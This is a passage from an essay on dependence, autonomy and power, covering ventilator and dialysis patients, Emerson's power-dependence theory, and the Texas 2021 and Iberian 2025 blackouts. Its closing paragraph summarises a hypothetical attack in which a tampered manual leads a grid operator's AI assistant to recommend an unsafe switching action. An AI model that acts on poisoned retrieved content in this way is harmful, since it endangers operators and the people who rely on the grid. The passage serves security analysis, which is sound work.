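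Some of the German patients came to regard the ventilator as an extension of themselves, much as Butler's second Erewhonian writer regarded machines as limbs. In disability scholarship, *This is my way* rethinks independence through the connections between disabled people and their assistive technology. Hill would resist this, because he thinks human dignity requires keeping people and machines apart as separate kinds of being. It is hard to see what dignity a ventilator user would gain from that separation. But users' sense that the ventilator is part of them doesn't settle whether they are autonomous, and *Composing adult lives with a ventilator* notes that the same technology can widen people's opportunities or make them feel they have lost control.

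Which of these happens depends a good deal on other people. Barbara Gibson interviewed ten men with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, twice each and had them keep video diaries. She reported in Ventilator-Assisted Living (2007) that most of them cared greatly about getting out of the house, but going alone wasn't safe because the ventilator could come loose. One man said he often stayed in because nobody could go with him. Among those living with their parents, public support ranged from 7.5 hours of attendant care a week to 45 hours of nursing, and the differences were unrelated to how much help they needed.

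Users have also changed the machines. *Who Invented the Possum?* (McGuire, 2024) studies *Responaut*, a British magazine that respirator users began producing in 1963. One contributor, Margaret Dixon Sussex, could work her respirator, heating, lights and telephone by nodding her head. She wrote that often "the more we are entangled by them, the more we are liberated". Another user, Pat Short, lived in an iron lung, a chamber that works the lungs by changing the air pressure around the body. After her husband Bill had a breakdown from the strain of caring for her, the two of them developed a switching device that let her do more without him, though it made her more dependent on machines. The magazine's contributors were probably more resourceful than most respirator users, many of whom could not live at home. Still, Sussex is a clear counterexample to Hill's inference, since she needed her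 respirator to live and could operate it herself.

### Doing things and deciding them

In *Factors Associated With the Autonomy of Patients Treated by Haemodialysis*, Achour, Béchade and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the autonomy of all 507 patients in one association's community dialysis centres in Normandy. Of these, 304 attended self-care units, which take patients after a hospital has trained them to run much of the treatment, and 203 attended satellite units, which have more nurses. The researchers distinguished four kinds of autonomy: technical (running the machine), clinical (control over decisions about one's health), functional (everyday activities) and organisational (doing treatment tasks without relying on an institution). Nurses recorded what each patient could do unaided.

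| Task | Self-care units | Satellite units |
|---|---|---|
| Getting dressed | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Setting up the machine | 51.6% | 2.5% |
| Measuring blood pressure | 49.8% | 17.2% |
| Programming the machine | 34.9% | 3.9% |
| Inserting the needles | 2% | 2% |

All these people needed dialysis, but they differed widely in how much of it they could run themselves. Younger patients did more, but the hospital that had trained them mattered too. After adjusting for age and illness, the researchers estimated that self-care patients from one hospital were about a fifth as likely to program the machine as those from the comparison hospital. The estimate is imprecise, and the hospitals may have trained different kinds of patients, but it fits the relational view that other people can make someone more or less autonomous.

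Most of these measures, however, count what patients do, and autonomy is more about deciding. A man who could learn to insert his own needles but prefers to have a nurse do it has lost no autonomy. Doing more may not mean having more autonomy either, because it can be a burden. In *Freedom and Confinement*, Vestman, Hasselroth and Berglund (2014) asked Swedish patients to write about home haemodialysis. The patients valued controlling their own treatment but felt alone with the responsibility. A participant in *Barriers and Facilitators to Home Dialysis Among Latinx Patients with Kidney Disease* took pride in connecting and disconnecting the machine without help. Patients in *Reconstructing Life with Chronic Kidney Disease in Contexts of Health Inequality*, a Chilean study, saw dialysis as both essential to survival and a limitation.

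Some users do mind needing the machine. Fan and colleagues quote a patient in Singapore who was disappointed to learn that it would be for life. But users mostly ask other people for a say in how they live with it. They want better information, equipment that fits, reliable repairs and carers who listen. *Mental health reported in adult invasive home mechanical ventilation through a tracheostomy* includes a Norwegian study of six people who used a ventilator around the clock. They wanted to help organise their care, make their own decisions and be taken seriously. Researchers asked these groups about their experiences but didn't ask them to rank having a say over the machine against being free of it, so the evidence that they prefer one to the other is indirect.

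For some users, having a say over the machine includes being able to have it withdrawn. One patient who used a ventilator for more than twenty hours a day was considering asking for withdrawal in the coming summer. Fan and colleagues found that discussing withdrawal gave some patients a sense of control at the end of life, mainly those with motor neurone disease or very high dependence. They caution against extending this to people who use a ventilator only at night.

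### From one patient to a whole city

One objection to using patients as a guide to Zion is that a patient can get help from a functioning society, while a whole society has no one outside it to help. In Denmark, a respiratory centre prescribes home ventilation and trained assistants monitor the user, according to *Work-Life Perceptions of Danish Personal Care Assistants*. *A qualitative study of experiences of health and social care* (MacLaren, Smith and colleagues, 2018), based on 17 interviews in Scotland, found that ventilator users needed a variety of services as well as their families. Somebody can bring a patient another machine if one breaks, but if all of Zion's air machinery breaks, the people who would repair it are suffocating too.

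The objection is right about a total failure, and the experience of patients gives no reason to think that a city could survive one. It is weaker when the machines are running normally, because most of the help a patient gets comes from other people, and a city's residents can help one another in the same way. A partial failure, such as one broken pump, leaves the engineers alive to repair it. A city can also keep spare machines and stocks, and most real cities have neighbours. Not every patient can count on quick rescue either. One carer in a Canadian study, whose husband needed a respirator to live, said that help was two hours away.

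The comparison also fails for withdrawal. A patient who asks doctors to stop the ventilator is deciding about his own life, while a council that turned off Zion's air would be deciding for everyone in the city, most of whom presumably want to live. The comparison works better for settings and upkeep, since residents can have some say in both through the council, though each has much less say than a patient has over a ventilator. Autonomy was originally a political word, as Cavalli points out, for a Greek city's ability to make its own laws, and a city could have that ability even if its residents needed machines to breathe.

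Both accounts of personal autonomy therefore allow a person to be dependent and autonomous at once, but under different conditions. Accounts like Frankfurt's and Dworkin's require the person to endorse living this way on reflection, which in practice takes honest information and chances to reconsider. Relational accounts require more of other people, since those who supply and maintain the machine have to keep it working, explain it and respond to what its user wants, without exploiting the user's need. One carer in the studies that Fan and colleagues reviewed was under pressure to change a patient's ventilator because the supplier no longer wanted to maintain it. A supplier who could apply such pressure at will would have dominating power over the patient even if he never used it. By the relational standard, Hamann can be autonomous although he doesn't understand the water recycling and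 would die without it, provided that the engineers answer his questions and carry out what the council decides.

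## When does dependence give power?

The supplier who wanted a patient's ventilator changed had some power over the patient's carer, because the patient needed the machine and couldn't easily get another. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the American sociologist Richard Emerson built a theory of power on these two conditions. He objected to calling people powerful without saying over whom. The same person may dominate one acquaintance and give way to another, so power belongs to the relationship rather than to either person.

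In Emerson's theory, B depends on A more when B badly wants something that A helps to provide, and less when B can get it elsewhere. What it would cost B to go elsewhere counts too. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. His central claim is that the two are equal:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B's power over A likewise equals A's dependence on B. Power in this sense may go unused for years. A's power becomes visible only when A demands something that B would rather not do. Dahl's measure, the change in the probability that B does it, could then detect that power.

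### A town and its heating company

Emerson gave no unit for dependence and left it to later research to find out how B's wants and alternatives combine. In *Interdependence and power* (1980), the American political scientist David Baldwin suggested a simpler description. B's dependence on A is how much worse off B would be if the relationship ended and B turned to the best alternative. Both of Emerson's factors affect this loss. If B hardly wants what A supplies, the loss is small, which is why Baldwin doubted that anyone could make others dependent by cornering the market in brussels sprouts.

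Suppose a town buys all its heat from one company for £4 million a winter, and its residents would pay up to £20 million rather than go without. If they have no other source, losing the company would leave them £16 million worse off (£20 million − £4 million). The company makes £1 million profit from the town and has nobody else to sell to, so losing the town would leave it £1 million worse off. If the residents could heat their homes with electric heaters for £9 million, losing the company would leave them only £5 million worse off. If a second company offered to heat the town for £4.5 million, they would be only £0.5 million worse off.

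| Town's best alternative | Town's loss if they part | Company's loss if they part | Company's power advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £16m | £1m | £15m |
| Electric heaters for £9m | £5m | £1m | £4m |
| Second company for £4.5m | £0.5m | £1m | −£0.5m |

The last column shows what Emerson called the power advantage, one party's power minus the other's. With no competitor, the company could raise its price by almost £16 million before the residents would rather go without heat. Once the second company arrives, the first can raise its price by no more than half a million pounds, and the residents can press for a cut of almost £1 million, even though they want heat as much as before.

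A second supplier may help less than it appears to in the table. If both suppliers burn gas from the same pipeline, the town still depends on whoever runs the pipeline. If the two agree on a price, they are in effect one supplier.

The figures also leave out costs that are hard to express in money. Baldwin pointed out that political, psychological and cultural costs have no common measure, and a death from cold is at least as hard to price. A poorer town might be able to offer only £8 million for its heat, though the cold would kill just as many of its people. The table should be used only to rank the three situations for one town.

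Baldwin also wanted any claim of dependence to specify who depends on whom, and for what. He noted that the United States might depend on Saudi Arabia for oil but not for talks on limiting nuclear weapons. The claim that "people depend on machines" fails his test because it doesn't specify which people, which machines or which service.

### When each side needs the other

Emerson argued that two parties who depend on each other equally still have power over each other. Suppose the heating company has borrowed heavily to lay pipes that can serve only this town, and would lose £16 million if the town left. Each now stands to lose £16 million, so the power advantage is 16 − 16 = 0, but each could still extract a great deal from the other. If each stood to lose only £1 million, the advantage would also be zero, but neither could get much out of the other. Emerson distinguished such cases by averaging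 the two dependences. He called this average cohesion, and it is £16 million in the first case and £1 million in the second.

As an example, he compared two casual friends with Nathan Leopold and Richard Loeb, the Chicago students who committed a murder together in 1924. He treated both relationships as balanced, but thought each person in an intense relationship may have profound control over the other. He also suggested that the relationship itself might control them both, which resembles the view that neither people nor machines are in control.

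Baldwin retells a story about mutual dependence that the British writer Norman Angell published in 1914. Two men are in a leaky boat, far from shore in a heavy sea. One rows and the other bails, and if either stops, both will drown. The rower threatens to throw the bailer overboard unless he bails harder, and the bailer replies that the rower would then drown too. Angell concluded that neither man could use force against the other. Each still has some power by Emerson's definition. If the bailer asks for a turn at the oars, the rower has a strong reason to agree.

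Neo's remark that people and machines need each other therefore does not show which of them has power over the other. It would be true even if being needed gave one of them no power, and this possibility matters most with machines.

### Four ways to change the balance

Emerson thought unbalanced relationships were unstable because the stronger party is tempted to use its advantage. The weaker party may respond by changing its values so that giving in hurts less. Emerson called this cost reduction and stressed that it need not change the balance of power, so the weaker party remains vulnerable to further demands. Forster's characters do something similar when they get used to stinking bathwater, although nobody has demanded that they accept it.

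Four other responses, which he called balancing operations, do change the balance. For the town and its heating company, they are:

1. *Withdrawal.* The residents want less of what the company sells. They put on coats and heat one room.
2. *New sources.* They find a second company or install wood stoves.
3. *Giving status.* They make the company value the relationship more, perhaps by naming the concert hall after it. Emerson noted that prestige costs little to give and that many people prize it.
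4. *Coalition.* They bargain as a group, so that the company can't make up for losing one customer by turning to the next. Emerson's example was organised labour.

Withdrawal and new sources reduce the residents' own dependence, so they work equally well if the heat comes from a boiler the residents own. Butler's Erewhonians took withdrawal to an extreme when they scrapped 271 years of inventions. A new source is a fallback, so a town with a spare pump depends less on the first one.

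Giving status and forming a coalition work by making the other party need the residents more, which changes its behaviour only if it wants something. A pump wants nothing, so honouring it has no effect. People could make sure that the pump runs only on fuel they control, which would be a mechanical version of a coalition. This might be a sensible precaution because it gives them another way to stop the pump, but the risk of losing fuel won't make the pump work better. The people who own or run the pump might work harder to keep the fuel coming, and all four operations can work on them. The council in Zion, for example, should probably honour the engineers who recycle its water.

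Essential services also limit withdrawal. People can manage with less heat, up to a point, but they can't decide to want less air.

Some experiments support the theory. Emerson reported that people conformed more to a group when they cared more about what it offered, and less when other groups accepted them. Those experiments studied people in groups, so they can't show that the equation holds for anything else.

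### Costs before and after adapting

A town that loses its heating in January can't install electric heaters everywhere that afternoon. In *Interdependence in World Politics*, a chapter of a book first published in 1977, Keohane and Nye (2012) distinguish two kinds of harm from dependence. Sensitivity is how quickly and how badly an outside change hurts a party before it changes its policies. Vulnerability is the harm it still suffers afterwards. In their example, two countries each import 35 per cent of their oil, so a price rise may hurt both equally at first. If only one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable.

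Suppose the town's winter lasts 16 weeks. The residents' sensitivity is the £16 million they lose over the winter without heat, or £1 million a week. Their vulnerability is the £5 million they still lose if they have electric heaters all winter, or about £0.31 million a week. If the heaters take four weeks to arrive, the residents lose £4 million while they wait and £3.75 million over the remaining 12 weeks. The total of £7.75 million is £2.75 million more than the table's figure for a town with heaters ready to use.

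Keohane and Nye argue that vulnerability is the more important source of power, because a party that can adapt easily won't fear a threat for long. They warn against judging vulnerability by how much a country imports. The United States imported about 85 per cent of its bauxite, the ore of aluminium, but whether this made it vulnerable depended on how much time and money substitutes would take. Baldwin objected to calling sensitivity a form of dependence. He wrote that American caviar prices may follow prices abroad, but no one has suggested that America is dependent on caviar.

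Keohane and Nye's ranking suits oil, where countries can survive the years that adapting may take, but it doesn't suit breathable air. If a city's only air plant stopped, people would die before they could build a second one, even if building it took less than a month. For air, the immediate harm is what matters, so only a fallback that is ready beforehand reduces dependence.

Even a large difference in vulnerability doesn't determine who will get their way. Keohane and Nye note that the weaker side may care more about the outcome and accept more suffering, as North Vietnam did against the United States. Pressure can also provoke retaliation, as it did when the United States used Japan's vulnerability to an embargo in 1940 and 1941 and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The town's £16 million is therefore better seen as a starting position in the bargaining than as a forecast of what the company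 will get.

### Who can do what is needed?

The Italian psychologist Cristiano Castelfranchi and his colleagues developed a theory of dependence between agents, which can be people or computer programs. Roughly, one agent depends on another if it has a goal that requires an action it can't perform but the other can. This gives the other agent power over it. *Dependence in games and dependence games* notes that dependence theory has several versions and no unified form.

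Sichman (1998), in *DEPINT*, turned one version into a computer simulation and illustrated it with a research laboratory. A telecommunications expert has to review a paper on signal processing, which he can't analyse. A colleague who can analyse it has to review a paper on telecommunications, so each needs the other and they are likely to trade. The telecommunications expert also wants to review a paper on software engineering, but nobody in the laboratory can analyse that one, so this goal gives none of his colleagues power over him.

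Dependence in this theory is always relative to a goal. The telecommunications expert can write a paper in his own field without help, so he is autonomous for that goal. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, likewise treat autonomy as relative to a goal and a resource needed for it. They add that belonging to a group can reduce or increase an agent's autonomy.

Two members of the laboratory have goals but don't know how to reach them, and Sichman expects them to accept any offer of collaboration. Councillor Hamann, who can't explain the water recycling, would also struggle to judge what the engineers ask for in return for keeping it running.

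This approach is useful because one has to name the action and whoever can perform it. In Zion, pumps move the water and engineers repair the pumps. Castelfranchi, Miceli and Cesta (1992), in *Dependence Relations among Autonomous Agents*, distinguish social from non-social dependence. Needing the engineers is clearly social, while needing the pumps seems non-social. They argue that one agent's dependence on another predicts the other's power to influence it. The engineers can therefore have such power over Hamann, but the theory gives no reason to think the pumps do.

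### A pump cannot refuse

All these theories assume a party that can withhold something. Emerson says each party to a mutual dependence can, to some degree, "grant or deny" what the other wants. Keohane and Nye say the less dependent party may be able to start or threaten a change in the relationship. The first principle of Sichman's simulation is that agents decide for themselves whether to help.

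According to Jaquette's lecture notes *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, the organisation theorists Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik made this condition explicit in 1978 by adding the supplier's discretion over the resource to Emerson's two factors. Every organisation needs electricity, for instance, but the electric company can't simply refuse to sell it. A law that forbids a heating company to disconnect anyone would therefore take away much of the company's power, even though residents would need its heat as much as ever.

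The failure of a town's only pump may do as much harm as a water company cutting off the supply, but the pump has no discretion. It doesn't choose when to fail and can't offer to keep running in return for a favour. Emerson wrote only about persons and groups, so his equation never implied that a pump has power. Anyone who extends it to pumps needs to explain what would count as the pump's demand.

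The amount of maintenance a pump needs doesn't depend on how much people need the pump. People must oil it, sometimes at night, or it will stop, which resembles a demand backed by a threat. But a heating company can demand more when people have no alternative. If it learns that its only competitor has closed, it can raise its price from £4 million to almost £20 million. A pump that needs £2,000 worth of maintenance a year needs the same amount whether it is the town's only pump or one of ten, even though the residents would pay far more to keep their only pump running.

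The leak in Angell's boat is similar. It forces one man to bail to stay alive, but it gains nothing from his fear, and he can bargain only with the rower.

If A can make B go without oil, A has potential power over how much oil B uses, but Baldwin argues that this only restates B's dependence on A. The claim becomes informative when A can use the oil to get something else. In his example, Saudi Arabia might use Japan's need for oil to change Japan's position on the Arab–Israeli dispute, whereas Egypt would probably fail with the same threat because Japan didn't depend on it for oil. Similarly, when people say that a pump has power over a town, they usually mean only that the town depends on it for water.

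The claim that "the machines have power over us" is partly right. Machines that nobody can do without expose people to harm, and Keohane and Nye accept that interdependence can have harmful effects that nobody intends. Machines also shape what people do, since somebody has to fuel them, repair them and be at home when the repairer comes. But machines can't use people's need for them to get something from those people.

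Somebody who spends every night tending a pump has somewhat different options from somebody who depends on a company, because the pump doesn't want anything. He can't persuade or shame it into letting him sleep, but it won't resist if he installs a second one, whereas a company might undercut a new competitor or buy it.

### When somebody can set terms

If the pump has an owner who can turn it off at will, the town's table applies again, and the residents' need for water gives the owner power over them. The owner may not have to ask for anything. Baldwin discusses "anticipated reactions", in which one party adjusts to what it thinks another wants without receiving any message. Japan might have changed its position on the Arab–Israeli dispute before Saudi Arabia said anything. Similarly, a council might drop its objection to the owner's new depot for fear of annoying him. Residents can predict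 what will make the pump itself fail, but they can't anticipate its wishes because it has none.

A machine might be able to set terms itself. The programs in Sichman's simulation have goals and record one another's goals and abilities. They can also send and reject proposals. These programs are simple, so withholding in this minimal sense may not require much of a mind, though their designer gave them their goals.

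A prepayment gas meter cuts off the gas when a family's credit runs out, but the power belongs to the company, which set the price. The meter enforces the company's terms and can't raise the price in response to the family having no other way to keep warm. A heating controller that could detect a competitor's closure and raise its own price would be able to use its customers' dependence to charge them more. Whether that power belonged to the controller or to its owner would still depend on who could change the controller's aim.

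People would also have a kind of power over a machine with goals of its own that they don't have over a pump. By Emerson's equation, they would have power over it to the extent that it wanted something they could provide and it couldn't get elsewhere. If it wanted fuel badly enough to bargain, a coalition that controlled the fuel could bargain with it and might change how it behaved.

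## How much do people depend on machines?

Baldwin measured dependence by what people would lose if they had to turn to their best alternative. That loss depends on which part of the machine fails. A heating system can have a boiler, a thermostat, and software that learns when the family is usually home and chooses the temperatures. If the software fails, the family can go back to setting the thermostat themselves. If the thermostat fails too, they can switch the boiler on and off by hand, which is inconvenient, but if the boiler fails, the house gets cold.

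Essential services have the same three layers: machinery, automatic control of the machinery, and AI within that control. People could depend on any of these, and the evidence is much better for some than for others. Blackouts have clearly shown that people depend on the machinery. They also show that a power grid, unlike a boiler, can't run without automatic control. By 2026, power and water operators had begun to use AI, but it is far from clear that anybody's light or heat depends on it.

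### Texas, February 2021

In mid-February 2021 an arctic front moved through Texas, and temperatures fell to 6°F (−14°C) in Austin and 10°F (−12°C) in Houston. Demand for electricity reached a winter record of 69,871 megawatts (MW) at 8 pm on 14 February, and at about 10 pm power stations began to fail in large numbers. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), an investigation by the US energy regulator and the organisation that sets reliability standards for North American grids, found that the main causes were frozen equipment and a shortage of the gas that many stations burn. Gas ran short partly because wells had frozen too. Texas could import no more than 1,220 MW because its grid is almost separate from its neighbours'.

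The operators were watching the grid's frequency. Alternating current in North America completes 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz), in step with the large generators that produce it. When people draw more power than the stations supply, the extra energy comes from the generators' spin, so they slow down and the frequency falls. Running too slowly can damage a generator, so automatic switches called relays disconnect it if the frequency stays low for too long. In Texas, about 17,000 MW of generation had relays that would act after nine minutes below 59.4 Hz. Losing that much would have made the shortage far worse and might have blacked out the whole grid.

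ERCOT, the company that runs the Texas grid, had already called on customers who had agreed to use less power in an emergency. After that, its operators could restore the balance between supply and demand only by ordering local utilities to cut off people's power.

| Time on 15 February | Further cut ordered | Total cut | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 59.944 Hz |
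| 1:45 a.m. | 1,000 MW | 2,000 MW | 59.820 Hz |
| 1:50 a.m. | 3,000 MW | 5,000 MW | 59.496 Hz |
| 1:55 a.m. | 3,500 MW | 8,500 MW | 59.306 Hz |
| 2:00 a.m. | 2,000 MW | 10,500 MW | Rising towards 60 Hz |

The Texas grid's frequency dropped below 59.4 Hz at 1:51 and stayed there for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. That left 4 minutes and 37 seconds of the nine-minute limit, according to ERCOT documents cited in ABC13's *Texas power grid was 4 minutes from catastrophic failure*.

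It's a little misleading as a measure of how close Texas came to a blackout. At 1:54 the frequency fell to 59.304 Hz, and at 59.3 Hz a different set of relays would have automatically cut off 5 per cent of demand. A few did act, because the frequency was so close to their setting. Cutting the full 5 per cent might have saved the grid before the nine minutes were up, or it might have destabilised the voltage and knocked out more power stations. FERC and NERC say that only a detailed simulation could show how far a blackout would have spread.

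The cuts grew to 20,000 MW that evening and went on for nearly three days. Operators had meant to rotate them so that each district would lose power only briefly. But they had to spare hospitals and police stations, and were supposed to keep at least a quarter of demand available for the automatic relays to cut, which left few districts to rotate. Some people went without power for as long as four days. The cuts also took electricity from gas wells and processing plants that were supplying the power stations, because most of the gas facilities the investigators surveyed weren't on the lists of places to protect.

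More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power. At least 210 people died, most of them in connection with the outages, according to a July 2021 count. The causes included hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning, and illnesses that the cold made worse. Burst pipes and power cuts lowered the water pressure, and authorities told more than 14 million people to boil their water. The city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations. Power, heat and water failed together there, though a household might have thought of them as separate services.

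### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The emergency in Texas developed over several hours, but on 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed less than half a minute after the first large loss of generation. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, and the times below come from their findings.

| Time in Spain | Event |
|---|---|
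| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, and the grid loses 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect, taking 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, taking 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | The frequency is falling, and the two countries' generators lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
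| 12:33:24 | The whole system collapses |

This took 27 seconds. The trade publication Digital Substation puts the cascade at about 90 seconds, apparently because it counts from the first small losses a minute earlier.

The trouble began with high voltage. A grid controls its voltage partly through reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Many generators absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage. If the voltage at a generator gets too high, a relay disconnects the generator to protect it. In Spain, this created a feedback loop in which each disconnection removed some of the absorption, so the voltage rose further and relays disconnected more generators.

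According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), many of the relays had settings that broke the rules or didn't suit the needs of the grid. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt lines, which left little room between the highest permitted voltage and the level at which generators disconnect. When the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage on the transmission side was only 417.9 kilovolts. According to the excerpt from the final report in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the voltage was more than 10 per cent above standard for just 16 seconds, too short to count as a voltage violation under the European rules for classifying incidents, which require 30 seconds.

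Both countries, like Texas, had automatic systems that cut off customers when the frequency falls. The systems worked but couldn't stop the collapse. Cutting demand helps when there is too little generation, but it doesn't lower a high voltage. It can even raise the voltage, because some of the customers cut off were also absorbing reactive power.

Digital Substation reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, which was all the electricity the two countries were using. Most power stations need electricity to start, so it has to come from outside or from one of the few plants that can start alone. Spain used both. Operators re-energised a line from France 11 minutes after the collapse and one from Morocco 20 minutes later, while several hydroelectric plants started on their own. Power Peak Digest reports that eight separate islands of working grid were running in Spain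 by 15:30. Portugal had two plants that could start alone, but both failed at first and only started at 16:11 and 17:26. ENTSO-E (2025) reports that the transmission grid fully recovered at 00:22 in Portugal and about 04:00 in Spain, roughly 12 and 16 hours after the collapse.

The blackout disrupted telephones, transport and emergency services. Spain's government released three days of strategic oil stocks in case hospitals and other essential services needed fuel for their generators, according to La Moncloa (2025), the prime minister's office. At least seven people in Spain and one in Portugal may have died because of the blackout, some from candle fires or generator exhaust. That count comes from *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, and is less reliable than the official figures above.

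At least 210 people died when Texas cut power equal to less than a third of its record demand, while perhaps eight died when Spain and Portugal lost all their power. The deaths may have been counted differently, but the weather and the length of the outages probably explain more of a difference this large. Most of the peninsula had power again after about ten hours on a spring day, whereas some Texans spent up to four days in freezing houses. The amount of power lost is therefore a poor guide to how much people depend on it.

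### How long people have

It's more useful to ask how long people can go without each service before they are in danger. The Texas power cuts give a rough answer for heat. They began early on 15 February, and by the next day a Houston newspaper was reporting that a grandmother and three children had died in a house fire while trying to keep warm with a wood-burning fireplace. A mother and her seven-year-old daughter died of carbon monoxide poisoning the same week. So the first deaths came within a day or two. Like some of the victims in Spain, these people died from what they were using in place of their normal heating, which can kill sooner than the cold does.

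A food shortage takes much longer to become dangerous. If deliveries stop, a household with a week's food can eat for that week, and most healthy adults could survive for some weeks after that. A power cut can shorten this by spoiling refrigerated food, but tins and rice will keep. Drinking water is more urgent, since people can survive only about three days without it.

A person with nothing to breathe has minutes. A closed space already contains some air, though, and simple arithmetic shows roughly how long it will last. Someone doing light work breathes out about 20 litres, or 0.02 cubic metres, of carbon dioxide an hour. The gas becomes an immediate danger at a concentration of about 4 per cent, before the oxygen has run out. If each person has *V* cubic metres of air, the time in hours is

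0.04 × *V* ÷ 0.02 = 2*V*

The International Space Station has roughly 400 cubic metres of living space and usually a crew of seven, which gives each person about 57 cubic metres. If the equipment that removes carbon dioxide stopped, the air would last about 114 hours, or nearly five days. This estimate assumes that the fans keep the air moving. Warm breath doesn't rise in weightlessness, so if the fans stopped too, carbon dioxide could collect around a sleeping astronaut's face much sooner. In a submarine compartment with 20 cubic metres of air for each sailor, the air would last 40 hours.

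The danger in a deep coal mine is different: methane seeps out of the rock and becomes explosive at about 5 per cent of the air. Suppose half a cubic metre of methane a minute enters a section of tunnel that contains 3,000 cubic metres of air. Without ventilation, the methane would reach 150 cubic metres, or 5 per cent, in five hours. The miners would have to be out by then, although they would still have plenty of oxygen.

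| Service | Situation | Time to danger | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | A person who can't breathe without a ventilator, with no battery or hand pump | Minutes | The body's need for oxygen |
| Heat | Households in freezing weather | A day or two until the first deaths | Texas in 2021, from FERC and NERC |
| Water | Nothing to drink | About three days | Rule of thumb |
| Food | A week's stock and no deliveries | A week until hunger, some weeks more until starvation | Rule of thumb |
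| Air in a space station | 57 cubic metres each, fans running | Nearly five days | Calculation above |
| Air in a submarine | 20 cubic metres each | 40 hours | Calculation above |
| Air in a coal mine | Methane entering at half a cubic metre a minute | Five hours | Calculation above |

The calculated times use round numbers for illustration and are not safety limits. All three assume that nobody has a fallback, but an astronaut may be able to leave in a docked capsule, a submarine may be able to surface, and miners can walk out if the way is clear. People without a fallback depend almost completely on the machinery, and the time in the table is how long they have to repair it.

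### Why operators can't take over

A house cools slowly enough for a family to work the boiler by hand, but a power grid changes too quickly for people to run it that way. FERC and NERC give enough figures to calculate how little time they would have.

During the February emergency, the spinning generators in Texas stored at least 254 gigawatt-seconds of energy. (A gigawatt is 1,000 MW, and a gigawatt-second is the energy one gigawatt delivers in one second.) Relays begin cutting off customers when the grid slows from 60 Hz to 59.3 Hz, a drop of about 1.2 per cent. Because the stored energy varies with the square of the generators' speed, that drop releases about 2.3 per cent of it, or 5.9 gigawatt-seconds. ERCOT keeps a minimum reserve of 2.3 gigawatts, which it originally set to cover the loss of a nuclear unit and the next largest unit at once. If the grid suddenly lost that much power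 and nothing else responded, the generators would make up the shortfall for 5.9 ÷ 2.3 = 2.6 seconds before the frequency reached 59.3 Hz.

In practice, the frequency falls more slowly because other generators respond. At 1:20 on the worst night, a small unit producing 23 MW failed, and the frequency dropped by 0.004 Hz in four seconds. If the effect per megawatt were the same, a loss a hundred times as large would take the grid from 60 Hz to 59.3 Hz in seven seconds, while an operator might still be reading the alarm.

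Grids therefore divide the work by speed. The fastest response comes from governors, devices on each generator that let in more steam, gas or water as soon as it slows. They act within seconds, without instructions from the control room. Next, automatic generation control, a central computer program, raises or lowers the output of several power stations to bring the frequency back to normal. Operators act last, by starting additional power stations, calling on customers who have agreed to use less, and ordering cuts. FERC and NERC say that operators usually order cuts by hand when the frequency is falling slowly, and that relays make them when it is falling fast. The operators in Texas had time to give five orders in 40 minutes only because governors and other automatic devices were responding from second to second.

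Spain's 2025 blackout shows that people can be too slow to control a grid's voltage by hand. ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a set of slides in which the expert panel explained its factual report to other engineers, distinguishes manual from automatic voltage control. Manual control includes connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. About 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use when the voltage began its final rise. Connecting the rest might have helped, but ENTSO-E found that operators couldn't do it in time because switching by hand takes too long.

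A large modern grid can't hand this part of its control back to operators without becoming a different kind of grid. More spinning mass would slow the fall in frequency, but to give operators five minutes to deal with the loss of 2.3 gigawatts, the generators would have to release 2.3 × 300 = 690 gigawatt-seconds while slowing to 59.3 Hz. That is 117 times what the Texas generators could have released. Batteries can supply the missing power instead, but they have to switch on within seconds, so they also need automatic control. A village with one small generator and patient residents might manage by hand.

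The devices people depend on here are fairly simple. A relay compares a measurement with a set number and opens a switch, much as a thermostat does. People choose that number long before the emergency, as with the boiler's gas valve. They sometimes choose badly, as some of the relay settings in Spain showed.

### What AI does now

Neither disaster is evidence of dependence on AI. Frozen equipment and a lack of fuel caused the Texas blackouts, and people ordered the cuts. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes the Iberian collapse to a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected. None of these was a decision by an AI system. Most blackouts, like burst water mains and broken boilers, show how much people need the machinery, and they would do just as much harm if it had never contained a computer.

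What AI does in essential services is harder to establish. In *SoK*, a security research review from Australia's national science agency, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) report that frontier AI is increasingly used in operations that support energy, water and other infrastructure. By frontier AI they mean large general-purpose systems such as language models and the agents built on them. The abilities they list include summarising a situation for an operator, writing code, using other software, and supporting or automating decisions. These range from advice to direct operation. A person who decides which power stations to start can ignore a program's forecast of tomorrow's demand, but if the program starts the stations itself, someone has to notice a mistake and intervene.

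Their main example is an advisory system. A grid operator buys an AI assistant that searches manuals and old incident reports to help diagnose faults and plan maintenance. An attacker tampers with one of these documents, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. A tired employee facing too many alarms accepts it. The case is hypothetical, and a person still gives the order, but it shows that advice can affect the grid when nobody has time to check it.

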